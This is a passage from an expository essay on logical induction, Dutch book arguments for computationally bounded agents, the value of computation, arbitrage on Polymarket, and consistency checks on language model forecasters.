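The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It shrinks any order that could take a copy over its budget in a plausible world. If a copy with a $1 budget is already 90 cents down in some plausible world, and its next order could lose another 20 cents there, the algorithm halves the order.

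All these copies form a pool, which trades a fraction 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of the order from the copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars. These fractions shrink fast enough that the pool can never lose more than $2, although it eventually includes every trader.

Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the pool has almost nothing to gain. Suppose the pool has only two traders and they bet on one sentence. At a price of p dollars, one wants to buy 0.7 − p tickets and the other 0.3 − p, where a negative number means selling. If their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the pool's order is

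⅔(0.7 − p) + ⅓(0.3 − p) = 0.567 − p, approximately.

At a price of about 57 cents, the first trader's purchases cancel the second's sales, so the pool makes no net trade.

A trader that keeps losing money has less and less influence on the price, because the algorithm shrinks its orders to fit its remaining budget. Suppose the second trader has about 6 cents of its budget left in a world where the sentence is true. At a price of 62 cents it would sell 0.32 tickets, which could lose it about 12 cents, so the algorithm halves the order to 0.16. After weighting, this exactly matches the 0.08 tickets that the first trader would buy, so the new price is 62 cents.

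With many sentences, the pool's order for one ticket may depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm cannot set each price separately. Instead, consider a rule that raises the price of every ticket the pool wants to buy and lowers the price of every ticket it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices the pool buys only tickets that cost $1 and sells only tickets that cost $0, so it cannot gain in any world. A program may be unable to find these prices exactly, but on day n it can try one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the pool could gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The pool's total gain therefore stays below $1, however many days pass.

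This makes the agent safe from every trader on the list. If the kth trader exploited the agent and never fell b dollars behind, its copy with a budget of b dollars would make the same trades from day k onwards. The pool would receive a fraction 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most $2 on the other copies, so its own gains would be unlimited. But the pool gains less than $1, so no such trader exists.

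The idea of choosing a price at which a continuous bettor cannot gain predates logical induction. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer used it in 2005 in defensive forecasting, a method for predicting events such as rain tomorrow. The forecaster knows the bettor's strategy and picks a probability at which the bettor makes no bet, or 0 or 1 if the bettor would always take the same side. Each result arrives before the next forecast. Logical induction extends the method to every efficiently computable trader and to all sentences at once, including some that may never be settled.

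### What a logical inductor learns

*Logical Induction* proves most of its theorems by showing that if the prices lacked some good property, an efficient trader could exploit them.

The price of each sentence converges. Suppose the price of a ticket instead fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy one ticket below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents, gaining at least 20 cents each time while never holding more than one ticket. The full proof replaces these sudden decisions with continuous ones.

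The prices are coherent in the limit. A provable sentence ends up at $1 and a refutable one at $0, since otherwise a trader could wait for the proof or refutation and then profit every day. If two sentences are incompatible, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices, for the same reasons as in the ordinary Dutch book theorem. Coherence in the limit is a modest achievement, though. An agent that prices every sentence at $0 until someone proves it, and at $1 afterwards, also ends up with the right price for every provable or refutable sentence.

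A logical inductor does better because it can learn a pattern before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. For each n, the sentence saying that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the run may take longer than the universe will last. The price of the nth sentence on day n provably approaches $1 as n grows, however slowly the proofs arrive. If the price were below 90 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents of profit and repeat. The paper compares the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of his earlier ones.

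The agent also learns how sentences are related. It may have no idea whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but its three prices on day n will add up to nearly $1 once n is large enough. It also sets sensible prices in Hacking's example of a remote digit of π. Suppose no efficient method, even one that uses the agent's prices, can find a group of very remote digits in which 7s are unusually common or rare. Then the agent's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for later and later digits in the sequence, and stays there until somebody can calculate the digit.

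A logical inductor handles a version of Reverser. If a sentence is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents, that price approaches 50 cents as n grows. Someone who could run the pricing algorithm exactly would know which side of 50 cents the price was on and could still win about 50 cents from each bet. Polynomial-time traders cannot do this because the algorithm takes too long to run.

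### Utility as an uncertain quantity

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* ends by proposing logical induction as a better foundation for his view than Jeffrey and Bolker's theory. The agent may revise its expectations however it likes, as long as they are not "(too easily) exploitable". It has what *Logical Induction* calls a logically uncertain variable instead of a utility function. Such a variable is a description that, according to the axioms, fits exactly one number, such as "1 if there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, and 0 otherwise". An agent can use the description without knowing which number it fits.

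For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the agent's expectation on day n is

Eₙ(X) = [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)] / n,

where Pₙ is the price in dollars on day n. For example, suppose that on day 4 the agent's prices for "X is above 0", "X is above ¼", "X is above ½" and "X is above ¾" are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1. Its expectation is their average, 0.55. The more obvious method is to multiply each possible value by its price and add up the results. But an agent that hasn't yet worked out that X has only one value might give high prices to several values at once and end up with an expectation above 1.

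These expectations converge as the prices do, and the agent learns to make them linear. Suppose the axioms prove for every n that one quantity is the sum of two others, and a program can describe all three efficiently. Then the agent's expectations on day n come closer to adding up in the same way as n grows. De Finetti required coherent prices on quantities to add up like this, and a logical inductor meets that condition only gradually.

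In Demski's button example, a press is worth 10 and never pressing is worth −10. Let X be 1 if there is ever a press and 0 otherwise, so the utility is 20X − 10. If a ticket on "there will be a press" costs 60 cents, the agent's expected utility is 20 × 0.6 − 10 = 2. The agent can calculate this without examining an endless history to find out whether X is 1 or 0.

Demski concludes that there is no longer any need for a utility function, which is true of the agent's calculations. But in the limit, the agent's expectation of X is the average value of X over the worlds consistent with the axioms, weighted by its limiting prices. A defender of utility functions can therefore say that the agent is estimating the average of a function on worlds, even though it never calculates that function. The theorems also cover only quantities with upper and lower bounds, so they don't help an agent facing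 the St Petersburg gamble.

Kosoy, in her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, says that Demski hasn't shown that logical induction can do what he wants. Her random program, whose chance of halting is the uncomputable number Ω, is a good test. A logical inductor can give a computable price every day for "the program halts", and these prices converge, but not necessarily to Ω. Some programs run forever although the axioms cannot prove it, and a logical inductor always keeps some credence that such a program will halt. So if the agent correctly prices the coin tosses that generate the program, its price for "the program halts", which serves as its expectation, settles above the correct value, Ω.

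### Waiting for a press that never comes

Demski admits that an agent using logical induction could put off pressing the button forever. Whether it does depends on what it gains by waiting.

If pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing is worth −10, an agent that stays certain it will press one day never does. But a logical inductor that never presses cannot stay that certain. The axioms of arithmetic prove only truths, so they could not prove that it will press, and the price of a sentence they don't prove always settles below $1. If the price of "I will press one day" settles at 99.9 cents, waiting is worth at most 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. After day 50, pressing immediately is worth more than that. An agent that compares the value of pressing with the value of waiting every day will therefore press eventually, although it could wait for a very long time if the price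 settled closer to $1.

The outcome is worse if waiting might bring a large reward. Suppose pressing is worth 5 until a certain program halts and 10 afterwards, and never pressing is still worth −10. The program actually runs forever, but the axioms cannot prove this. The agent's price for "the program halts" need not approach the truth, so suppose it settles at 90 cents. If the agent plans to press only once the program has halted, it values waiting at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. That is more than the 5 it would get by pressing now, so it waits every day and ends up with −10.

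Another theorem in *Logical Induction* makes this behaviour look even stranger. The agent learns not to expect the program to halt within n steps, 2ⁿ steps, or any other number of steps that a program could calculate from n. It still thinks the program will probably halt, and it keeps waiting because it doesn't mind how late the reward comes.

Demski replies that the agent has examined its own decision-making as well as it can, and that such reasoning is bound to be fallible. He accepts that the system's builders might strongly object to its behaviour, and leaves open how they could teach it to avoid the mistake. His reply is a fair defence of the agent's beliefs, but being unexploitable is a weak test, because an agent can pass it and still lose everything it cares about.

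### How much protection the guarantee gives

The guarantee's most serious weakness is that it applies only in the long run. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, it is still a logical inductor. An agent that has to bet next Tuesday therefore learns nothing from the guarantee about whether its prices that day are any good.

Early mistakes can be very simple. *Logical Induction* gives the example of an agent that on day 17 prices a sentence at 1 cent and the conjunction of that sentence with another at 12 cents. Anyone who knows what "and" means could buy a ticket on the sentence, sell one on the conjunction and be sure of gaining at least 11 cents. The criterion doesn't require checks for such mistakes, though a designer could add them without losing the long-run guarantee, at least if they change the prices on only finitely many days.

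The algorithm's proof limits what each trader can win, but the limit can be enormous. Since the pool gains less than $1 and can lose at most $2 on its other members, the copy of the kth trader on the list with budget b gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. This limit is $768 for the fifth trader with a budget of $3, and about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth with a budget of $1.

There is also no general way to find out how long the agent needs. Suppose a program could take any provable sentence and any margin of error, and name a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of $1. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence was provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a later day than the program named on which the price was still too low. If the sentence was provable, the first search would eventually succeed. If it wasn't,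 its price would settle below $1 and the second search would eventually succeed. Since no program can decide provability, no program can name such days. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly criticizes the theory for giving no useful estimates of how much computation a limited reasoner will need for a given task, and no upper limits on what such a reasoner can do.

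The algorithm is also far slower than the traders it resists. It may have to try a vast number of possible price lists, and it tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences the pool is trading. A better algorithm might avoid much of this work, but the argument with Reverser shows that none can run in polynomial time. We therefore can't describe the guarantee as protection against rivals of comparable cognitive power, unless "comparable" includes rivals that compute much less than the agent does.

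*Logical Induction* accepts that its algorithm is impractical and compares it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about what it will observe and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can do this, but statisticians now commonly use methods that combine the forecasts of many experts and give more weight to the accurate experts. Logical induction might be useful in the same way, since each of its traders can correct a single inconsistency without having to predict anything. That is a reason to study the theory, but it doesn't strengthen the guarantee for an agent that has to bet now.

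Another objection is that the choice of polynomial time is arbitrary. According to the paper, the framework doesn't depend on this choice, and polynomial time is used because polynomial-time programs are convenient to combine. If traders were limited to n² steps, the agent would learn fewer patterns but could run faster. This flexibility is useful to an engineer, who can set the limit according to the opponents the agent is likely to meet. It is less helpful to a philosopher who wants to know what rationality requires, because the same prices could be rational under one time limit and irrational under another.

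Whether we can ignore losses that are hard to find depends on why sure losses matter. If they matter because somebody might take the agent's money, it is reasonable to ignore losses that no realistic opponent could find. But Armendt and Christensen treat the loss as a sign of an inconsistency that exists whether or not anyone bets, and an inconsistency doesn't disappear because it is hard to find. On their view, a logical inductor is at best an agent that gradually removes its inconsistencies. That may be all we can ask of a program, but the argument is then about how well an agent learns, rather than whether a rational agent's beliefs must be coherent.

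### From prices to choices

A logical inductor sets prices but does not choose actions. An agent that uses those prices to make choices may miss useful evidence. For example, if it always takes a sure 50 cents, it may never find out that another option would usually have paid more.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a standard for choices instead. They are particularly interested in situations that contain a description of the agent, such as games in which other players predict what it will do. Assuming that an agent knows every logical truth can lead to contradictions in these situations, because the agent would already know the result of the calculation it uses to decide.

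In their theory, a hypothesis recommends choices and promises rewards. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. Suppose that each day an agent can take either 50 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if the answer to a long calculation is even. A hypothesis might pick out certain days and promise that the tickets on those days will pay an average of 80 cents. The agent tries the advice on some of those days. If the tickets pay about 80 cents on average, it should follow the advice, even if it cannot do the calculations itself. If they pay only 30 cents, it can ignore the advice on most days but must keep testing it. It can make these tests rarer and rarer, for example on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that their average daily cost approaches zero.

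This standard doesn't need a bookmaker, and an agent can fail it without being open to a sure loss, by ignoring advice that would have earned it more. But like logical induction, it is a requirement on an endless sequence of decisions and does not settle what the agent should do on any particular day. It may not settle how agents should treat each other in the long run either. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies their agents can converge to when they play against each other. Folk theorems in game theory show that many different patterns of behaviour can be stable, typically including any that give each player more than it could guarantee on its own.

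## How much more computation is worth spending

An agent that a bookmaker can exploit may lose a fortune or a fraction of a cent. The Dutch book theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a bookmaker who is sure to win a cent can win a million dollars by multiplying every stake. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no test when it looks for them in the probabilities that language models give. But no computing agent can remove every flaw from its prices, so it needs to know how much money a flaw could cost it and how much computation it would take to fix.

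### Measuring a guaranteed loss

To compare flaws, we have to limit the stakes. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane did this by dividing the agent's guaranteed loss by the amount at stake. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stake. The stake on a ticket is what it pays if it wins, so the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses 20 cents on a total stake of $2, or 10 cents per dollar.

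We could instead divide the guaranteed loss by the sum of what the agent could lose on each bet. That sum is $1.20 here, because the agent paid 60 cents for each ticket, so the guaranteed loss is 17 cents per dollar. The table applies both measures to this agent and to the earlier one that bets on a digit of π. The bookmaker does best against each agent by making every ticket the same size.

| Agent | Guaranteed loss with $1 tickets | Loss per dollar of total stake | Loss per dollar the agent could lose |
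|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain | 20 cents | 10 cents | 17 cents |
| 0.2 in each even value of a digit of π and 0.1 in each odd value | 50 cents | 5 cents | 33 cents |

The agent betting on rain is more incoherent by the first measure, and the agent betting on π is more incoherent by the second. The first measure is more useful when a bookmaker has to stay under a cap on total stakes, and the second is more useful when the agent has to put down a deposit to cover each bet.

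A guaranteed loss can also measure how far an agent's credences are from coherence. According to *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), De Bona and Finger proved in 2015 that if the stake on each ticket has a fixed limit, the largest guaranteed loss equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, with each change weighted by the limit on its ticket. The agent betting on rain could become coherent by lowering one credence from 0.6 to 0.4, a change of 0.2, so its largest guaranteed loss is 20 cents when no ticket pays more than $1.

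*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives a similar result for bets placed at different times, when the agent can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an agent's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.7. Tonight it will hear a forecast and revise that credence, and its possible new credences average 0.5 when weighted by how likely it considers each forecast. The bookmaker can in effect sell it a rain ticket for 70 cents now and a no-rain ticket for an average of 50 cents tonight, using side bets on the forecast to even out the second price. The agent pays $1.20 for a guaranteed dollar. If D is the difference between the two credences, the bookmaker can take at most D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth, which here is 0.2/1.2, or a sixth. The result concerns only whether the agent's valuations are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate, and either 0.7 or 0.5 might be an accurate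 forecast.

### Getting closer to coherence

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argued in "Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?" (2018) that an agent that can't be fully coherent still benefits from getting closer. One benefit is a smaller guaranteed loss to a bookmaker. If each of the agent's credences moves halfway towards any coherent set of credences, the price of every package of bets also moves halfway. At the coherent prices no package guarantees the bookmaker a profit, so at the halfway prices he can guarantee himself at most half of what he could before. For example, if the agent changes its credences in rain and no rain from 0.6 each to 0.55 each, it loses 10 cents on the two tickets instead of 20.

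This argument requires the agent to know which coherent credences it is aiming for. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 in each of "it will rain", "rain will fall" and "it won't rain". It notices that the first and third don't add up to 1 and lowers the first to 0.4. The bookmaker can still sell it tickets on the second and third for $1.20, so the correction gains the agent nothing. Lowering the third credence to 0.4 instead would have made all three coherent. This is easy to see with three statements, but with hundreds, finding coherent credences to aim for may take more computation than the agent has available.

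An agent can also protect itself by refusing every bet that doesn't give it a margin, which takes little computation and doesn't require correcting any credences. If the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and no rain insists on a margin of 10 cents per ticket, it will pay only 50 cents for each and will no longer face a certain loss. The margin an agent needs is exactly its loss per dollar of total stake, so 5 cents would be enough for the agent betting on π. The drawback is that the agent will turn down good bets that offer less than the margin.

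People probably do something like this already. In an online discussion of utility functions, one participant says that any action takes effort and rules out other actions, so they act only when the benefit passes some threshold, which greatly reduces the number of Dutch books they would ever accept. Another points out that losing money every day matters only if the daily amount is large.

### When to stop checking

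One reader of Demski's essay on utility functions suggested that we might need a stricter limit than efficient computation, so that an agent doesn't use a lot of computation to gain the last bit of utility. As a made-up example, suppose an agent that checks its prices for t steps will still lose 100/t dollars to a bookmaker, and each step costs 1 cent. Its total cost is then 100/t + 0.01t dollars.

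| Steps of checking | Remaining loss | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $10.10 |
| 50 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| 100 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $10.10 |

The agent should stop after 100 steps and accept a loss of $1, because the hundredth step reduces the loss by slightly more than a cent and the next would reduce it by slightly less. If it kept going until the bookmaker could win only 10 cents, it would spend $10 on computing.

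In general, if the loss is a/t after t steps and each step costs c, the best number of steps is the square root of a/c. An agent with cheaper computing should check for longer, but unless steps are free, it should accept some loss. The best number of steps also depends on how many bookmakers the agent expects to meet. If it has a 1% chance of meeting one, the expected loss is 1/t and it should stop after 10 steps, although it would lose $10 if they met. If it will use the same prices against 10,000 bookmakers, it should check for 10,000 steps, after which it will lose a cent to each.

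On this view, being exploitable is sometimes the best an agent can do. A defender of the standard argument can reply that the agent's prices are still inconsistent, and that the model only explains why the agent tolerates the inconsistency. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the agent chose badly.

### Calculations that pay only at the end

The model assumes that each step helps a little less than the one before. An agent can often arrange this by starting with the corrections that take the least computation and add the most value, but some calculations have no value until they are complete.

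Suppose N is the product of two unknown primes, each hundreds of digits long. An agent has to quote a price for 100 tickets that each pay $1 if the smaller prime ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so the agent quotes 25 cents each. A rival who knows the factors gains $75 by buying the tickets if the smaller prime ends in 7, and $25 by selling them otherwise. The agent's expected loss is ¼ × 75 + ¾ × 25 = $37.50.

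The agent could search for the factors, but ruling out a million candidates gives it almost no information about the last digit. Its expected loss stays at about $37.50 until it finds the answer, then drops to zero. If each step costs 1 cent, the agent should complete a search that takes 3,000 steps but not start one that takes 4,000. The first model implies that the agent should stop partway, which is a mistake in both cases.

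Stopping early can make sense when the agent doesn't know how long the search will take. Suppose a quick method has an even chance of factoring N in 1,000 steps, and if it fails, factoring N will take a million more steps. Trying the quick method costs $10 and saves $18.75 on average, so the agent should try it. If it fails, the agent should give up, because the remaining steps would cost $10,000.

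A rival can also make earlier computing worthless. Suppose an agent will lose $10 to a rival who computes for longer, and both pay 1 cent a step. If the agent computes for 300 steps, the rival can compute for 301 and make $6.99. The agent is safe only if it computes for about 1,000 steps, which leaves the rival nothing to gain, but the agent has then paid $10 to avoid losing $10. If the rival gives up, the agent would do better to stop computing too, and then the rival has a reason to return. The best amount of computing therefore depends on what the other side does. The agent would probably do better to limit the size of its bets, which reduces what the rival can win without requiring the agent to compute for longer.

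### Limits on a trader's total profit

Logical induction appears to avoid this race, since it limits the total that any efficiently computable trader can ever win. For the fifth trader on the algorithm's list, with a budget of $3, the limit calculated earlier was $768. The trader's average daily winnings therefore approach zero, and can't exceed 77 cents over the first thousand days or a tenth of a cent over the first million. If the trader gains at least $1 from each mistake it exploits and never loses on its other bets, it can exploit at most 768 mistakes.

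Even with this limit, the agent may be unable to afford the losses, since they could all come in the first week. The limit also applies to each trader separately, not to what all traders can win together, since there are infinitely many traders and their limits grow quickly along the list.

The guarantee also leaves out the cost of computing. The algorithm has to run every day, and its daily workload grows without limit. An agent that never corrected its prices might lose 50 cents a day to one trader forever. Running the algorithm would limit the total loss, but if the agent pays for each step, it may eventually spend more than 50 cents a day on computing. The agent therefore can't use the guarantee to decide how long to run the algorithm.

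Demski would like a similar guarantee for choices. In the discussion of his essay, he suggests that an agent with no optimal policy could aim to keep the total loss from its mistakes below some limit. He expects this to be harder for utility than for beliefs.

### The value of a calculation

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality in 1971. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort, while one with type II rationality takes both into account. A type II agent therefore needs some way to estimate how useful a calculation will be before doing it.

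The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed such a method around 1990. The value of a calculation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. In the first umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 10 times the chance of dry weather, or 4. The agent could run a weather model that will change its estimate of the chance of rain from 0.6 to either 0.3 or 0.9, and it considers these results equally likely. If the estimate becomes 0.3, leaving the umbrella is worth 7, so the agent changes its choice and gains 2. If it becomes 0.9, the agent still takes the umbrella and gains nothing. The expected improvement is therefore ½ × 2 = 1, and the agent should run the model if the time it takes would lose less than 1 unit of utility.

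If the model could only change the agent's estimate of the chance of rain to 0.55 or 0.65, leaving the umbrella would be worth 4.5 or 3.5. The agent would take the umbrella in either case, so running the model would be worth nothing, even though it would make the agent better informed. Removing an inconsistency that affects none of the agent's future choices would also be worth nothing.

Considering every possible series of calculations would take too long, so Russell and Wefald valued each calculation as if the agent would act immediately afterwards. This simplification can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose two independent calculations are each equally likely to raise or lower the value of leaving the umbrella by 0.75. One favourable result would raise it only to 4.75, still below the value of 5 for taking the umbrella, so neither calculation is worth doing alone. But there is a 1/4 chance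 that both results are favourable and raise it to 5.5, so doing both is worth ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125. Similarly, the thousands of steps in a search for prime factors can be worth doing together even if no single step is worth doing alone.

DRMacIver, in *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory*, objects that the theory ignores the effort of making decisions. It requires an agent to rank any two gambles, but the closer they are in value, the harder they are to rank. This leads to Fredkin's paradox, that the hardest choices are often those that matter least. A comparison may even be impossible to finish, for instance if the chance of winning each gamble depends on whether some program ever halts. DRMacIver thinks the agent should not care in such cases. A real agent chooses almost at random between nearly equal options, and picks the better one more reliably as the difference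 grows.

Russell and Wefald's account supports this advice. If two options differ by at most a cent, calculating which is better can't be worth more than a cent. The advice is less safe if someone can offer the agent the same choice a million times, because the losses could then add up to $10,000. But an agent that keeps losing money can also learn from it. DRMacIver gives the example of a gambler learning which of several slot machines pays best. The gambler's favourite keeps changing and may cycle among the machines, but it changes less often as the results come in. A bookmaker can keep taking money from such an agent forever only if the agent keeps making the same decisions regardless of experience.

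### Deciding how long to decide

Estimating the value of a calculation is itself a calculation, so it also takes time and computing power. An agent that tried to decide whether the estimate was worth making would need a further estimate, and so on without end.

In smooth cases, a rough guess avoids most of this problem. In the first model above, any number of steps from 50 to 200 costs at most $2.50 in total, compared with $2 for the best number. If an agent guesses 50, working out the best number could save it at most 50 cents, so it shouldn't spend more than 50 steps doing so. A rough guess can be much more expensive when a calculation is useful only once it is finished. An agent that stops a 3,000-step search after 2,900 steps spends $29 and gains nothing.

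Another way to stop is to satisfice, as Herbert Simon's agents do, by taking the first option that is good enough. In a 2021 discussion on the website LessWrong, a commenter suggests that people learn what counts as good enough from the quality of decision they can usually achieve. Once they reach that level, the returns from further thought are probably falling fast, so they can move on. The rule fails when no option is good enough, because the person then keeps searching for one that doesn't exist. One remedy is to lower the standard as the search goes on, but how fast to lower it again depends on the value of time.

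Russell later proposed judging the agent's whole program instead of its separate decisions about thinking. A program is "bounded optimal" if no other program that could run on the same machine would do better in the same circumstances. Such a program doesn't have to prove that it is using its time well, so the regress stops. The designer has the difficult task of finding the program, but may have years to do it and can use the result many times.

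The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass applied a similar idea to games. Their players choose programs instead of actions, and a player's payoff depends on both the outcome and how much computation its program does. This can change familiar results. In rock-paper-scissors, the usual advice is to choose at random. But if choosing at random takes more computation than a fixed choice, and so lowers the payoff, a player facing a random opponent does better by always playing rock. The opponent will then switch to paper, and no pair of strategies is stable. The race between the agent and its rival had no stable outcome for much the same reason.

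Cooperation can also be stable when computation lowers players' payoffs. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat, for a known number of rounds. By the standard argument, each will cheat in the last round, when the other can no longer retaliate, and therefore in the round before, and so on back to the start. But a player has to count the rounds to know which is the last. Halpern and Pass show that if rewards shrink over time and counting lowers a player's payoff by more than cheating in the last round would raise it, both players can do best by cooperating first and then copying each other's previous move.

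Applied to Dutch books, this approach lets a rational agent use prices it knows are incoherent if every program that would fix them takes more computation than the fix is worth. But it also makes rationality depend on the machine, so two agents with the same beliefs and prices could differ in rationality because one has a faster computer.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

The best evidence about how much incoherence costs in practice comes from prediction markets. On Polymarket, people trade YES tickets, which pay $1 if an event happens, and NO tickets, which pay $1 if it doesn't. Together, the two tickets for an event always pay $1, so anyone who can buy both for less makes a certain profit through what traders call arbitrage.

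Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. For 7,051 of the 17,218 possible events these markets covered, the YES and NO prices at some point allowed arbitrage of at least a few cents on the dollar. The study included 1,578 markets that list several outcomes of which exactly one will happen, such as the possible winners of an election. In 662 of them, the YES prices added up to noticeably more or less than $1.

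These figures may overstate the opportunities. If nobody had traded a ticket recently, Saguillo and colleagues used its last price for up to two and a half hours, so some of the gaps may combine prices that were never available together. To find out what traders earned, they examined each account's trades and counted purchases made within about an hour of each other as one strategy. They estimate the total profit at $39.6 million. The most successful account made about $2 million from 4,049 trades, and the top ten made about a fifth of the total.

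| Kind of inconsistency | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Prices of YES and NO for one event | $10.6 million |
| Prices of different outcomes in one market | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two related markets | $0.1 million |

The first two kinds are easy to find by adding up prices. To find the third, somebody has to notice that two markets are related, for example when one is about who will win an election and the other is about the winning margin. For two markets with n and m events, a simple search might have to check 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ combinations. Saguillo and colleagues reduced the work by comparing only markets on the same topic with the same closing date, and merging all but the four most heavily traded outcomes in each market. They then asked a language model which combinations of outcomes were possible.

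For the US election of November 2024, this left 46,360 pairs of markets. The model classed 1,576 as related, an automatic test reduced these to 374, and a manual check left 13. Many of the errors came from confusing different elections or from looser connections, such as the one between winning a swing state and winning the presidency. Saguillo and colleagues list profits of about $95,000 for the 13 pairs, a quarter of one per cent of the total. The opportunities were mostly small and arose when few people were trading.

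This fits the idea that the first and simplest checks bring most of the benefit. It isn't strong evidence, because the study looked only at pairs and left out the looser connections, which may be worth more. It also doesn't report what the traders spent on computing and staff, so we can't tell whether anyone searched for the right length of time. Even simple arbitrage carries some risk, since the NO ticket may become more expensive after a trader buys the YES ticket. A trader who buys every YES ticket in a market for a total of 98 cents may also have to wait a year for the dollar, and a savings account might have paid more over that time.

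Prices can be inconsistent even when every trader is coherent. If one person will sell a YES ticket for 45 cents and another will sell a NO ticket for 45 cents, each may have coherent credences. They disagree about the event, and the arbitrageur profits by buying both tickets.

### Removing inconsistencies from a forecaster

The forecasts of a single language model are closer to the credences of one agent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of logically related events and calculated how much an arbitrageur could be sure of winning. They limited the stakes by treating the model as a market maker, a dealer who changes the price as people trade. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to r gains log r − log p dollars if the event happens and log(1 − r) − log(1 − p) dollars if it doesn't,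 using natural logarithms.

Suppose the model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The trader moves both to 0.5. On the true statement he loses log 0.6 − log 0.5, or about 18 cents. On the false one he gains log 0.5 − log 0.4, or about 22 cents, so he makes about 4 cents whichever statement is true. For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the sure gain is about 1 cent, and Paleka and colleagues count a gain of this size or larger as a failure. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9. Both totals are off by 0.1, but the second pair allows a sure gain of almost 6 cents.

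The study applied ten kinds of check to questions from forecasting websites and questions generated from news articles. OpenAI's 2024 model o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the website examples and 52% of the news examples. It failed about as often when the same question appeared in different words. It did better on the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, with failure rates of 27% and 18%.

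More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Its correlation with the arbitrage measure was 0.62 for the website questions and 0.49 for the news questions, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation varied by consistency check. It was 0.92 and 0.71 for a rule about conditional probabilities, but for negation it was 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other. The researchers acknowledge that they tested few models and that part of the correlation may arise because better models do better on both measures.

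Paleka and colleagues then tried to remove the inconsistencies. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, gets a model's forecasts for a question and related questions, replaces them with the consistent forecasts that an arbitrageur would move them to, and returns the new forecast for the original question. They also applied the program to its own output, up to four times. With the negation check, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds take 16 forecasts to answer one question unless the program reuses some of them. High costs limited the experiments to a few combinations of checks on one small model, GPT-4o mini.

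The program made the model more consistent on the checks it used, and further rounds increased the benefit, which was greatest for negation. But the program didn't reliably make the model more consistent on other checks or its forecasts more accurate. Even on the check it uses, one round may leave forecasts inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of that. The program averages neighbouring forecasts and returns about 0.55 for the first and 0.65 for the second, which are still 0.1 apart.

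The result for accuracy is compatible with de Finetti's proof that coherent credences can be closer to the truth in every world, because that proof concerns the total error over all the statements. If the model changes forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain to 0.5 each, the squared error for rain alone falls from 0.36 to 0.25 if it stays dry but rises from 0.16 to 0.25 if it rains. Somebody who asked only about rain could therefore spend computation on the correction and get a worse forecast. A forecaster can also be consistent with almost no computation and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation and rewording checks perfectly.
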